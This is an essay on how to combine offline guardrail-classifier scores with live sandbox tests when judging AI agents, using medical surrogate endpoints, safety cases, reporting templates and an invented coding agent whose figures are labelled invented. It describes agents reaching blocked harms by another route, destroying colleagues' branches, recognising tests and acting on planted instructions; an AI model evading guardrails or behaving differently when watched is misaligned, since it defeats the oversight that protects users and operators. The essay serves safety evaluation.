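Each auto mode figure supports a claim about one set of actions, runs or sessions. A company deploying an agent wants a broader conclusion, that the agent will be safe with its own staff and systems. Getting there from test results takes several steps, and each step adds a premise that needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Extra premise | Evidence for the premise |
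|---|---|---|
| The classifier separates the safe and unsafe examples in this dataset | The labels are right | Independent labelling, with the rate of disagreement |
| It separates new examples of the same kind | The dataset is a fair sample, and nobody tuned the classifier on it | Results on examples the developers never used |
| The guarded agent does less harm in this sandbox | Unsafe actions reach the classifier, and the agent doesn't get round a block | Paired live runs with and without the guardrail |
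| It does less harm in similar deployments | Real tasks, tools and users resemble those in the sandbox, and the agent doesn't behave differently in tests | Comparison with logs of real use, or a randomised rollout |
| The deployed system is acceptably safe | The remaining harm is tolerable, and no serious hazard lies outside the tests | An agreed limit on harm, a search for other hazards, and monitoring after release |

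A live test can establish that a guardrail reduces harm in a sandbox even if nobody has scored its classifier offline. An offline score, if available, helps explain the reduction. Evaluators who have only the offline score must argue for the premises about coverage and blocks instead of measuring their effect.

The step from sandbox to deployment is harder to check. Kaur notes that a clean test result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless some premise links the two, because the dangerous situation could be almost absent from the test and present in nearly every real session. If none of the test repositories holds a colleague's unmerged work, evaluators can't infer from a thousand clean runs how the agent would handle such work at a company where every repository contains some. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*,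 call this missing premise situation-generalization. Evaluators who judge an agent's safety from the model's written answers also need scaffold-generalization, the premise that those answers carry over to what the model does once it has tools and other software around it.

The final claim also differs in type because it concerns the level of harm rather than a reduction in it. A guardrail that cut unsafe completions from 38% to 19% would be a big improvement, but few people would call a 19% rate acceptably safe.

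### Offline scores as surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers have studied a similar inference for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measure they use in place of the outcome that matters to patients, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to collect, but it can be badly misleading. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. They enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the surrogate had already improved. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, more than double the death rate on placebo, where 26 of 743 had died, according to Journal Watch.

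Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish two relationships that people often confuse. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate tend to do well on the final outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome, which researchers can establish only by comparing many trials.

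A surrogate can predict outcomes at the individual level without doing so at the trial level. In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those with no detectable tumour left at surgery after drug treatment relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no detectable tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death (R² = 0.03). In another breast cancer setting, the effect on survival without disease explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival, so survival without disease was a much better surrogate.

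For a guardrail, the individual-level question is whether the actions it flags are more dangerous than the ones it allows, which researchers can answer with a dataset. The trial-level question is whether changes that improve the offline score also reduce harm when an agent runs. Suppose a new prompt raises a guardrail's recall from 80% to 90% by catching a type of attack that the company's agents never encounter. The guardrail now separates safe from unsafe actions better, but live harm stays the same.

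Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies the trial-level test to software built on language models. He treats each change to a product as one trial, with an effect on the offline score and an effect on the live outcome. For a guardrail, the developer who observes an offline gain of *x* needs to know

P(the change does not reduce live harm | offline gain = *x*)

If this probability is below some limit, the developer can release the change without a live test. If the probability that the change helps is below the limit, the developer can drop it. If neither probability is below the limit, the change needs a live test.

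Even a fairly good surrogate leaves most changes undecided. Schultzberg gives an invented example of a customer-support agent with 200 past changes and a true R² of 0.6. With the limit at 10%, a developer could release the 14% of changes that raise the offline score by at least 2.9 percentage points and drop the 6% that lower it by at least 3.0. The other 80% would still need a live test.

Estimating R² is also difficult. In the same example, sampling error in both measures would make the R² appear to be 0.24 instead of 0.6. Mixing different kinds of change can raise the estimate instead. Schultzberg constructs two groups, each with an R² of zero, that give 0.81 when combined. The same could happen if someone pooled chat classifiers, which might do badly both offline and live, with specialised agent guardrails that do well on both. The offline score would appear to predict live results even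 if it were useless for choosing between two agent guardrails.

Schultzberg also analysed 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy. A model rated how clearly readers could tell from each headline what they would get. The headline changes' effects on that rating explained 2.3% of the variation in their effects on clicks. Both measures were fairly precise, so noise can't explain the weak relationship. The likely reason is that the rating measured informativeness, while clicks measured engagement.

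An offline score is a plausible surrogate for live harm, but guardrail studies so far provide far too few pairs of offline and live results to measure how well it works. OSGuard's live test covered one guardrail, and *AgentDoG 1.5* compared four.

Buyse and colleagues describe one way surrogates fail that applies closely to agents. Doctors may give stronger treatment to patients who do poorly on the surrogate, which evens out survival between the groups. Similarly, an agent may respond to a block by trying another route, which changes what happens next. In both cases, a real improvement in the surrogate can fail to improve the outcome.

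### Sandbox results as a surrogate for deployment

A sandbox result is also a surrogate for harm in deployment, so it needs the same validation. Evaluators would need to measure the effect of each of a set of changes in both the sandbox and real use. A randomised rollout of a guardrail would provide one such pair of measurements. Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto mode sessions doesn't, because users or their administrators chose the mode.

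This evidence becomes harder to collect once a company relies on sandbox results. If it releases every change that passes and measures real-world effects only for doubtful ones, it won't notice when passing stops predicting safety. Schultzberg recommends running a proper experiment on a random sample of the changes that would have gone straight to release. For serious harms, even that may produce too few events to measure the effect. Companies could count blocked attempts or near misses instead, but those are also surrogates.

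A validated surrogate can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, ten older trials gave an R² of 0.98 between effects on tumour progression and effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues explain that more treatments had become available for patients whose tumours had progressed, so early effects no longer determined how long patients lived. New models and tools could similarly weaken the link between sandbox results and behaviour in deployment, because they change what an agent can do after a refusal.

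People can also apply a bad result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's findings from recent heart-attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence. Applying UK AISI's 8% rate of unauthorised actions to office work would be the same mistake.

### The four combinations

In this table, a good live result means little harm with the guardrail on.

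| Offline | Live | Likely explanation | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The guardrail works on these tasks | The agent rarely attempted harm, the guardrail and grader missed the same cases, or the agent recognised the test | Run the tasks unguarded, and have people read runs that the grader passed |
| Good | Bad | The dataset doesn't represent the agent's unsafe actions | Low coverage, another route after a block, or false alarms from the grader | Trace each harmful action in the logs |
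| Bad | Good | The agent rarely attempts harm on these tasks | The dataset is harder than the tasks, or the guardrail blocks nearly everything | Run the tasks unguarded, then use an agent instructed to attempt harm |
| Bad | Bad | The guardrail doesn't work | The tests use a stricter definition of harm than the company does, or the tasks defeat even acceptable agents | Relabel a sample with the company, and run an agent it already trusts |

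When a guardrail does well offline but badly in live tests, as OSGuard's did, evaluators can usually find the reason in the logs. If a harmful action never reached the classifier, the problem is coverage. If the classifier allowed the action, the dataset probably lacked similar cases, and evaluators can add this one. If the classifier blocked an earlier attempt and the agent succeeded another way, better recall on single actions may not help much. An action graded as harmful may also turn out to be harmless, in which case the grader needs fixing.

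A poor classifier with a good live result is easier to misread, because a company may credit the guardrail for the agent's good behaviour. If the agent attempts harm in a share *a* of runs, the formula behind the OSGuard forecast gives a harm rate of *a* × (1 − coverage × recall). When *a* is small, the harm rate is low even if the guardrail works badly. Suppose an agent tries a harmful deletion in 1% of runs and every action reaches the guardrail. A recall of 20% gives a harm rate of 0.8%, and the chance of seeing no harm in 100 independent runs is about 45%. With a recall of 95%, that chance rises to about 95%, so a result with no harm is only about twice as likely with the better guardrail.

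If the agent rarely causes harm even without the guardrail, as in Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude, seeing no harm with the guardrail on gives little reason to trust it with a different model or against a new kind of attack. Evaluators can test the guardrail itself by telling an agent to attempt the harm or by using a more vulnerable model.

A guardrail that prevents harm only by blocking almost everything should have a low safe-success rate, provided agents can't pass the tasks by doing nothing. Sometimes they can. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline booking tasks.

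A guardrail that does badly in both the classifier results and the sandbox tests is usually a bad guardrail, but harm in the guarded runs doesn't prove that it had no effect. It may have halved a very high rate of harm, which only a comparison with unguarded runs would reveal.

### When two results corroborate each other

Passing both the offline and live tests is stronger evidence that a system is acceptable than passing one, but how much stronger depends on how independent the results are. Suppose that on each test, an acceptable system passes 90% of the time and an unacceptable one passes 30% of the time. Passing either test alone then triples the odds that the system is acceptable. If the two results are independent, passing both multiplies the odds by nine.

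Suppose that half the time, the live result merely repeats the offline one because the tests have something in common. Passing both then multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by about 4.4. If the live result always repeats the offline one, the second pass adds nothing and the odds only triple. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is acceptable would be 90% if the live result never merely repeated the offline one, 81% if it did so half the time, and 75% if it always did.

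Tests can unintentionally share weaknesses. If one team writes both the dataset and the sandbox tasks from the same list of hazards, neither test covers a hazard missing from the list. If both use the same definition of harm, a mistake in the definition affects both. A guardrail and a grader built on the same model can miss the same actions. Caban also points out that graders can agree perfectly about a distorted input, such as the run in the Korea-Singapore test where the simulated user invented a flight reservation.

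Evaluation awareness is another weakness that live tests share. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it recognises a test, every live test measures that strategy. Kaur argues that running more of these tests can't reveal more about the model than the strategy itself does. A fixed dataset avoids most of this problem when the guardrail is a separate model, because the agent can't change the rows. Combining an offline test with a live test may therefore provide more evidence than combining two similar sandbox tests.

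The best corroboration comes from a prediction that could have been wrong. Evaluators can measure coverage and recall, forecast how much the guardrail should reduce harm, and then run the live test. A match like the one in Wang, Wang and colleagues' figures for Llama Guard 3 Vision supports both the result and the explanation for it. Two high percentages alone don't support the explanation, since they could be high for unrelated reasons.

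### One composite score

A single score makes a company's decision about whether to release a system easier to state and check, and it lets buyers rank several guardrails. If evaluators set the formula beforehand, they can't emphasise whichever of the two results turns out better.

The trouble is that a composite lets a good result compensate for a bad one. Take an equal-weight average of offline recall and live safe success:

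| Guardrail | Offline recall | Live safe success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| B | 65% | 90% | 77.5% |

Few users would consider these guardrails equally good. Developers could also raise the average by improving the offline score, which usually takes fewer resources, while the agent became less safe. If a guardrail gained 20 points of recall and lost 10 points of safe success, its average would rise by five points. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls a similar problem proxy displacement, in which people treat a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex without evidence that it is one. Combining the results also doesn't add evidence. Kaur notes that relabelling or aggregating a result can't make it more informative about the system than the original data.

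A composite score is easier to defend when its weights come from evidence. Economists use a surrogate index, which combines several early measures according to how well they predict a later outcome. Schultzberg suggests the same approach for several offline graders. With enough past changes and measured deployment outcomes, evaluators could estimate how much weight to give offline recall and sandbox harm. The score would then forecast real harm, and evaluators could check it against later outcomes.

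Until that evidence exists, a company that needs a yes-or-no answer can set a separate minimum for each result and require the system to meet both. That way, it doesn't have to assume that ten points of recall matter as much as ten points of safe success.

### Should only live evidence count?

Some evidence supports ignoring offline results altogether. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that questions about hypothetical situations differ from an agent's work in their inputs, possible actions, interactions and internal processing. In their example, a prompt tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would copy itself. A real agent would have to piece this together from emails, company files and casual chat messages. It would also have many possible actions, and nobody would ask it whether it would copy itself.

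This is a strong argument against using written answers to judge an agent's behaviour, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their reasons as preliminary and consider the question empirical and still open. The argument is weaker against offline tests of guardrails, because guardrails also read and label text in deployment.

Anyone who holds the "live only" position because offline scores are surrogates should reject sandbox scores too, since a sandbox differs from deployment in its tasks, users and data. That would leave only harm to real users as evidence. It is more reasonable to ask how well each surrogate predicts that harm.

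Live tests also can't easily measure rare hazards. If an agent attempts a certain harm once in 1,000 runs, evaluators would need about 100,000 runs to test the guardrail on 100 attempts. An offline test needs only 100 labelled examples. If the guardrail catches 90 of them, and the examples are independent, the 95% interval for its recall is about 83% to 94%. The live runs would cost far more, and their results would still vary from one repetition to the next.

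*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes staged evaluation modelled on the phases of clinical trials. For guardrails, offline tests could decide which versions are worth testing live, and then check small changes between live tests. That second use is reasonable under a few conditions:

- The dataset includes unsafe actions that the current agent proposed in recent live runs.
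- The agent's model, tools and harness haven't changed since the last live test.
- The change to the guardrail resembles earlier ones whose offline gains did reduce live harm.
- Evaluators still run live tests on a random sample of the changes that pass offline.

A prompt edit that fixes several known misses may meet these conditions. Replacing the agent's model doesn't, and neither does letting the agent retry after a block when it previously had to stop. Even when the conditions hold, the offline test only supports continuing to use an earlier live result, and can't replace a live test that nobody has run.

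### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. The argument divides a top-level claim into smaller claims until each has direct evidence. Evaluators can therefore use offline and live results to support different claims instead of averaging them.

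*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) distinguishes several ways evidence can combine. In a fusion argument, several sources inform the same claim. In a conjunctive argument, every premise must be true. In a disjunctive argument, one true premise is enough.

Take the claim that an agent won't destroy colleagues' branches at an unacceptable rate. The argument might have three premises, all of which must hold:

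- The guardrail recognises harmful deletions well enough.
- Every way of deleting a branch goes through the guardrail.
- The agent doesn't cause the same harm another way after a block.

The offline test mainly supports the premise about recognition. Inspecting the harness supports the premise about coverage, and live tests support the premise about the agent's reaction. If evaluators are 90%, 90% and 80% confident in these premises, and their doubts are independent, they should be about 65% confident that all three hold. Averaging the three numbers gives 87%, which would considerably overstate the strength of the argument. These percentages are levels of confidence in the premises, so 90% confidence that recall is high enough is different from a measured recall of 90%.

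The company could also keep backups, so that its argument holds if at least one protection works. If it is 90% confident that it could restore any deleted branch in time, and this is independent of the other premises, its confidence that at least one protection works rises to about 96%. The backups would not be independent if the agent's account could also delete them.

Fusion applies where both tests provide evidence about the same premise. Offline recall and the share of harmful deletions that the guardrail blocked in live runs both provide evidence about recognition. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) gives the example of software testing and formal verification, a mathematical check of a program. Each can support the claim that the system is fit for use even if the other provides no confidence. Offline and live results can each support a claim about recognition in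 the same way, to the extent that they don't share data, labels or models.

A well-organised argument can still be weak. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims without telling decision-makers how likely those claims are to be true. It recommends checking the logic and expressing confidence in the top-level claim as a probability, partly to find which doubts matter most. In the branch example, more offline rows would help little if the main doubt were about what the agent does after a refusal. Even complete certainty about recognition would raise the 65% only to 72%.

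Kaur also suggests treating a safety case as unsound if it claims more confidence than the evidential ceilings of all its evidence allow. Kaur hasn't worked out how to add up those ceilings, and doubts that the idea will fit real safety cases, which mix measurements with qualitative arguments. But a reviewer can already do the calculation for a single claim that depends on a count of clean runs.

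## What a combined report should contain

To check a claim based on clean runs, a reviewer needs to know how many independent scenarios the evaluators used, and reports often omit details like this. Anthropic, for example, published miss rates for auto mode's classifier without the number of misses. A standard list of contents makes such gaps easier to notice:

| Part | Fields |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | The claim in one sentence; the decision that depends on it and who will make it; the users, tasks and harms it covers; the highest acceptable rate of harm |
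| System tested | Versions of the model, harness, tools and guardrail; prompts and decoding settings; the guardrail's threshold and inputs; which safeguards were on; the agent's permissions; network access; dates; who ran and paid for the tests |
| Offline results | Source of the examples; who labelled them, what each label covers and how often the labellers disagreed; all four outcome counts, in total and by category; any examples the developers used for tuning |
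| Live results, with and without the guardrail | Numbers of tasks and runs; safe successes, unsafe completions, harm without completion and harmless unfinished runs; changes task by task; excluded runs and the reasons; the grader's error rates |
| Link between the two | Coverage; recall offline and live; the forecast rate of harm; the observed rate |
| Disagreements | Size of the gap between forecast and result; how the harm happened in each unsafe run; explanations nobody has tested |
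| Limits | Hazards missing from the tests; differences from real use; signs that the agent recognised the test |
| Retained evidence | What the evaluators kept, where, for how long, and who can inspect it |

Each count needs a unit, such as runs or actions. UK AISI reported unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 runs, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that those 10 runs contained 19 separate actions. Dividing 19 by 122 would mix the two units and give a meaningless rate.

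A combined report needs more than the names of a model and a benchmark to identify the system tested. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ties every run to the tasks and their environment, the controller (the component that chooses the actions), and the operating conditions. One of its studies compared different controllers on the same web tasks. Switching from clean conditions to live, stressed ones reversed the controllers' ranking in all 12 comparisons. The study measured performance under load, not safety, but a guardrail that times out on a busy server could cause a similar reversal in a safety test.

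Zhong and colleagues also decide which runs may support a published claim. A run qualifies only if it has a complete log, a final verdict, and a record of the versions used. Their main release admitted 930 rows of results and excluded 1,184. The excluded rows include trial runs and set-up checks that were never meant as evidence, and the software records a reason for each rejection, so the exclusions aren't a sign of cherry-picking.

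A safety report should include runs that end without a final verdict. For example, an agent may delete a colleague's branch and then crash before the run gets a verdict, and excluding that run would remove a real harm from the results. Evaluators should grade such runs from whatever evidence remains. If they can't determine what happened, they should report the run as undecidable and calculate the harm rate twice, once counting all undecidable runs as safe and once counting them all as unsafe.

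### A short report on an invented agent

Pruner, a coding agent that tidies repositories, and all the figures in its report are invented. Pruner's developer wants to release it to every customer. Before testing, the developer decided that harm should occur in no more than 5% of runs on tasks designed to contain a hazard.

Pruner 2.3 can delete branches with shell commands or through the hosting service's web page. Its guardrail, version 1.4, reads the user's messages and the proposed shell commands, and blocks any command whose risk score reaches 0.7. The guardrail doesn't check actions on the web page. The sandbox had no internet connection, and the model's other safeguards were on in every run. An outside group labelled the offline examples, and the developer's staff ran the live test.

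The guardrail's offline results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Safe actions | 32 | 1,568 | 1,600 |
| Total | 392 | 1,608 | 2,000 |

Recall was 90% (95% interval: 87% to 93%), and the false-positive rate was 2% (1.4% to 2.8%). The developers hadn't used any of these examples for tuning.

For the live test, the staff ran 120 tasks five times each without the guardrail and five times each with it:

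| Outcome | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 432 | 438 |
| Unsafe completion | 81 | 44 |
| Harm without completion | 15 | 10 |
| Unfinished, no harm | 72 | 108 |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

The number of harmful runs fell from 96 (16%) to 54 (9%). Resampling whole tasks gives a margin of ±4.1 percentage points for this 7-point reduction. The number of harmful runs fell in 18 tasks, rose in 4 and stayed the same in 98. The guardrail hardly changed the number of safe successes, because most of the runs it made safe ended with the task unfinished.

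In the unguarded runs, 98 of the agent's 140 unsafe actions were shell commands, so coverage was 70%. Before switching the guardrail on, the staff used this and the offline recall to forecast the harm rate:

16% × (1 − 0.70 × 0.90) = 5.9%

They then compared the forecast with the guarded runs:

| | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 70% | 75 of 114 unsafe actions (66%) |
| Recall on the actions that reached the guardrail | 90% | 60 of 75 (80%) |
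| Unsafe runs in which the agent went straight to the web page | 29 | 28 |
| Unsafe runs in which the guardrail allowed the harmful command | 7 | 15 |
| Unsafe runs in which the agent used the web page after a block | 0 | 11 |
| All unsafe runs | 36 (5.9%) | 54 (9%) |

The observed rate is 3.1 points above the forecast. The margin of error from the choice of tasks is about ±3.0 points and would be wider if it included uncertainty in coverage and recall, so the gap could be due to chance. However, according to the logs, the agent got round a block in 11 runs, and the forecast was calculated on the assumption that this would never happen. The guardrail also missed eight more harmful commands than expected. Most were buried in long scripts, which were rare in the offline examples.

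Fixed checks of the repository's state graded the runs. People read all 150 runs that the checks flagged and confirmed the harm in each. They also read 150 randomly chosen guarded runs that the checks had passed and found no harm. The checks could still have missed harm in up to 2% of the guarded runs they passed, which would raise the harm rate in guarded runs from 9% to about 10.8%.

The test didn't include attackers, lost passwords or damage to anything except branches. It also can't show how often Pruner would cause harm in ordinary work, because every task was designed to contain a hazard. The developer will keep the full logs and final repository states for three years.

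### What the invented results support

The same results could easily lead to stronger claims than they justify:

| Overstated | Supported |
|---|---|
| The guardrail stops 90% of unsafe actions. | The guardrail caught 360 of 400 unsafe actions in a fixed dataset, but about 30% of the agent's unsafe actions in the sandbox took a route it doesn't check. |
| Pruner is 91% safe. | With the guardrail on, Pruner caused harm in 54 of 600 runs on tasks designed to contain a hazard. |
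| The offline and live tests agree that the guardrail works. | The guardrail reduced harm in the sandbox from 16% to 9% of runs, a smaller reduction than the offline result suggested. |
| The guardrail makes Pruner safer at no cost to users. | Harm occurred in 42 fewer runs, but 36 more runs ended unfinished. |
| The guardrail would cut harm by 44% for customers. | It cut harm by 44% on these tasks, and the effect in customers' repositories is unknown. |

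Pruner doesn't meet the developer's 5% limit. Even with perfect recall, the forecast would be 16% × (1 − 0.70) = 4.8%, just below the limit, and the true rate would probably be higher because the agent sometimes used the web page after a block. Extending the guardrail to the web page is therefore a better next step than improving its offline score. In the meantime, the results might support a small trial on repositories where every deleted branch has a backup, though the company would need to show that the backups work.

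### Decisions to make before seeing the results

Pruner's guarded runs could give several headline rates. Harm occurred in 9% of runs, and 7.3% of runs were unsafe completions. Leaving out the 108 harmless unfinished runs raises the harm rate to 11%. If 21 of the 120 tasks had at least one unsafe guarded run, the rate per task would be 17.5%. Each rate is legitimate, so a developer who chose one after the runs could make the guardrail look better or worse without changing any data.

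Before testing, the evaluators should therefore write down:

- the main claim, the main measure and the highest acceptable rate of harm
- what counts as harm, including harm that the agent later repairs
- the guardrail's threshold and all its other settings
- how they will choose the tasks, how many times they will run each one, and when they will stop
- the rules for excluding runs and for handling crashes, cheating and undecidable cases
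- how they will grade the runs and measure the grader's mistakes
- how they will calculate the forecast and its uncertainty

Evaluators can finish the offline test and the unguarded runs first, since they need those results to forecast the guarded results. They should then save the forecast in a dated file before starting the guarded runs. If they calculate coverage after seeing how the guardrail performed, they may be tempted to classify borderline actions so that the forecast fits.

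Evaluators will still discover things they didn't plan for, such as Pruner's switch to the web page, and should report them as unplanned. If they then change the guardrail, they need new tasks to measure the improvement, because they used the old ones to develop it.

### Existing standards and guidance

In their survey of trustworthy agents, Qi and colleagues propose the closest existing template for a combined report. It covers the system and its guardrails, the possible attackers, the test scenarios, the limits for release, the results, and plans for monitoring after release. They also recommend 95% confidence intervals, separate results for each type of scenario, and a bundle of settings and grader prompts so others can repeat the test.

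The template lists "offline + sandbox results" as a single item without explaining how to relate the two. A developer could follow it by printing Pruner's 90% recall beside its 9% harm rate and never mention coverage. The survey defines a "decision coverage rate", but that is the share of actions with complete logs. A deletion through the web page could have a complete log even though the guardrail never received it.

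Qi and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb for safety-critical work, that catastrophic events should occur in fewer than 0.1% of runs on high-risk scenarios. By the rule of three, a test with no catastrophic events would need about 3,000 independent scenarios to support that limit, far more than Pruner's 120 tasks.

Published checklists cover other parts of a report. Caban describes model cards, which document a model's intended use and limitations, and EvalCards, a template for disclosing how evaluators carried out a test. Caban proposes adding a measure of agreement between graders, which EvalCards don't require. Caban also cites a review of ten popular agent benchmarks that found reporting gaps in all ten and flawed tasks in seven. A complete model card could therefore still present results from a flawed test.

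In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding when an agent exceeds its limits during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is by NIST (technical standards), the NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the title doesn't refer only to systems more capable than people.

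The guidance recommends giving agents clear limits on their task, restricting their network access to approved destinations, using fresh infrastructure for each run where possible, and limiting communication between agents. A combined report should state whether the evaluators took each of these precautions, because they affect how to interpret a live result. The agencies were writing about incidents, so they don't provide a format for ordinary test results.

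NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as a significant action that breaches the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. They treat an action caused by a planted instruction as directed, even though the user didn't ask for it. A live report should therefore count hijacked runs separately from runs in which the agent breached the limits without being directed to. Filtering tool outputs could reduce the number of hijacked runs, but it wouldn't have prevented any of Pruner's deletions.

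According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask organisations to meet any legal requirements that already apply to them, including duties to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. Sharing further details about control incidents and near misses is voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. Signing the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. The Act's duties apply to the developer of the model, so they don't guarantee a report on an agent that another company builds with the model.

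A report that relied only on fixed datasets would also leave large gaps in the evidence about serious risks. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with a list of model capabilities relevant to the AI Act. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Some sandbox tests may cover these capabilities.

### Whether the logs can support the claim

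If Pruner's developer had kept only a pass or fail for each run, the total of 54 unsafe runs would be the same, but nobody could check whether the agent had switched to the web page after a block. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of weakness. It uses the term "reconstructability" for whether the records from a test are enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on.

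The proposal divides a decision into eight properties. They include what the agent did, what permission it had, what the monitor saw, and whether anything suggested that the agent knew it was being tested. For each property *p*, Solozobov lists the records needed and scores the share that exist and belong to the decision in question:

*r*ₚ = records present / records required

A claim usually depends on several properties, and its main score is the lowest *r*ₚ among them. A detailed log of tool calls therefore can't make up for missing information about what the guardrail received.

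The software released with the paper uses a simpler method. It checks twelve fields for a whole run, such as the exact model version, the tools and permissions, the raw messages, the identity of the grader and a way to replay the run. Each field scores 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if missing, and the overall score is the average. Solozobov applied it to four existing records:

| Record | Present | Partial | Missing | Score |
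|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of a coding session | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Public log of a graded web-research task | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Log from the Inspect test harness, using a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Artificial log built for the demonstration | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

The two public logs have the same average score but are missing different information. The coding log doesn't identify any grader, while the research log includes a grader's verdict but has a weaker record of the messages and tool calls. The research log is more useful to a reader who wants to check the grading, so the list of missing fields matters more than the average score.

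The scores also overstate how much evidence the logs contain. Solozobov acknowledges that two of the twelve fields can come from outside the log. The person doing the scoring supplies the purpose of the evaluation, and the software adds a statement of remaining uncertainty. Both fields count as present for the coding log, and excluding them would lower its score from 0.458 to 0.35.

This is a very small demonstration by a single author, with no new model runs. The highest-scoring log is artificial. Nobody prepared the public logs as evidence for a release decision, so their low scores aren't a criticism of the people who shared them. Solozobov chose the required records himself and hasn't yet tested whether other experts would choose the same ones. The results show that the software can detect missing records, but not that a higher score leads to better safety decisions.

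Reconstructability measures whether someone could check a claim, not whether the claim is true. A high score therefore wouldn't mean that an agent was safe or that a grader was right. For example, a complete log can show beyond doubt that the agent deleted a colleague's branch.

The software also includes a stricter check that would be useful in a combined report: it fails a run if any risky tool call lacks a score from a named monitor. In an artificial payments example, a monitor scored only one of three risky steps, missing a transfer and a record deletion. The log named the monitor, so a reader could easily have assumed that the monitor had checked every risky step. For Pruner, a check like this would have identified the web-page deletions automatically if the developer had listed them as risky actions.

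### When evaluators find a fault later

Detailed records also help when someone finds a problem after publication. Anthropic, for example, could search its past test runs for unauthorised access because it had kept records of them.

Suppose the staff discover a fault in the mock hosting service six months after the Pruner report. In 20 of the 120 tasks, the service had rejected every deletion but reported success to the agent. The branches survived, so the state checks recorded these runs as safe even if the agent had tried to delete a colleague's work.

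If the staff recorded each run's task and mock service version, they can quickly identify the 100 affected guarded runs. They can then remove those tasks and recalculate the rate, which gives 54 of 500, or 10.8%. If they also kept the tool calls, they can count the attempted deletions and may not need to discard the runs.

If only the totals remain, the staff don't know which runs to correct. In the worst case, the agent would have caused harm in all 100 affected runs, making the guarded rate 154 of 600, or 25.7%. The true rate could be between 9% and 25.7%, and the staff would have to repeat the test to find out.

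Repeating a live sandbox test may not reproduce the original behaviour, because an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants identified this as a problem for investigators. The developer may also have withdrawn the model before the test is repeated. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guidance recommends preserving model weights and test environments to the extent an investigation needs them. Outside evaluators usually can't keep the weights, so they depend on the developer to preserve them.

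For each run, evaluators should keep:

- the full log of messages, tool calls, tool outputs and guardrail decisions
- the state of the environment before and after the run
- the network traffic
- the versions of everything in the system, with hashes of the prompts and settings
- the grader's verdict, its reasons and any human corrections

They also need an index of which published figures depend on which runs. Without one, they may find every run affected by a fault but miss a table that used those runs.

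The agent must not be able to change these records, so the sandbox should send each one, as soon as it is created, to storage the agent can't access. Evaluators can also publish a hash of the complete archive with the report, so anyone who later receives the archive can confirm that nobody has altered it. Eurasia Review adds that a record of an incident should separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended.

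Little settled guidance exists on how much to keep. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging needs to change for AI incidents, and that it could then update its log-management guidance on where records come from and how they are used as forensic evidence. Until then, evaluators need to choose a retention period and state it. A reasonable minimum would be the time the tested version remains in use, plus enough time to investigate problems that users report late.

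### Length, secrecy and leaked tests

A report with all these fields could run to dozens of pages, and few people making a release decision would read it. The first page can give the claim, the live results, the forecast and the most serious limits. The rest can go in an appendix, with the data in a format other researchers can analyse.

The work is also expensive. Eurasia Review warns that if only the largest laboratories can meet a reporting standard, smaller teams will be less able to find and share dangerous failures. It suggests shared templates and test facilities. A small team could also drop some fields without losing the main benefit. Counts, versions, coverage and paired live results take little extra effort once the team has run the tests, but having people check a large sample of the grader's results may cost more than the runs. If the team skips that check, it should state that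 the grader's error rate is unknown.

Publishing the exact commands that Pruner's guardrail missed would give attackers a list of ways to destroy users' work. Qi and colleagues recommend sharing overall results and edited traces but leaving out exploit text and sensitive tool settings. The developer can give the full details to a regulator or an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

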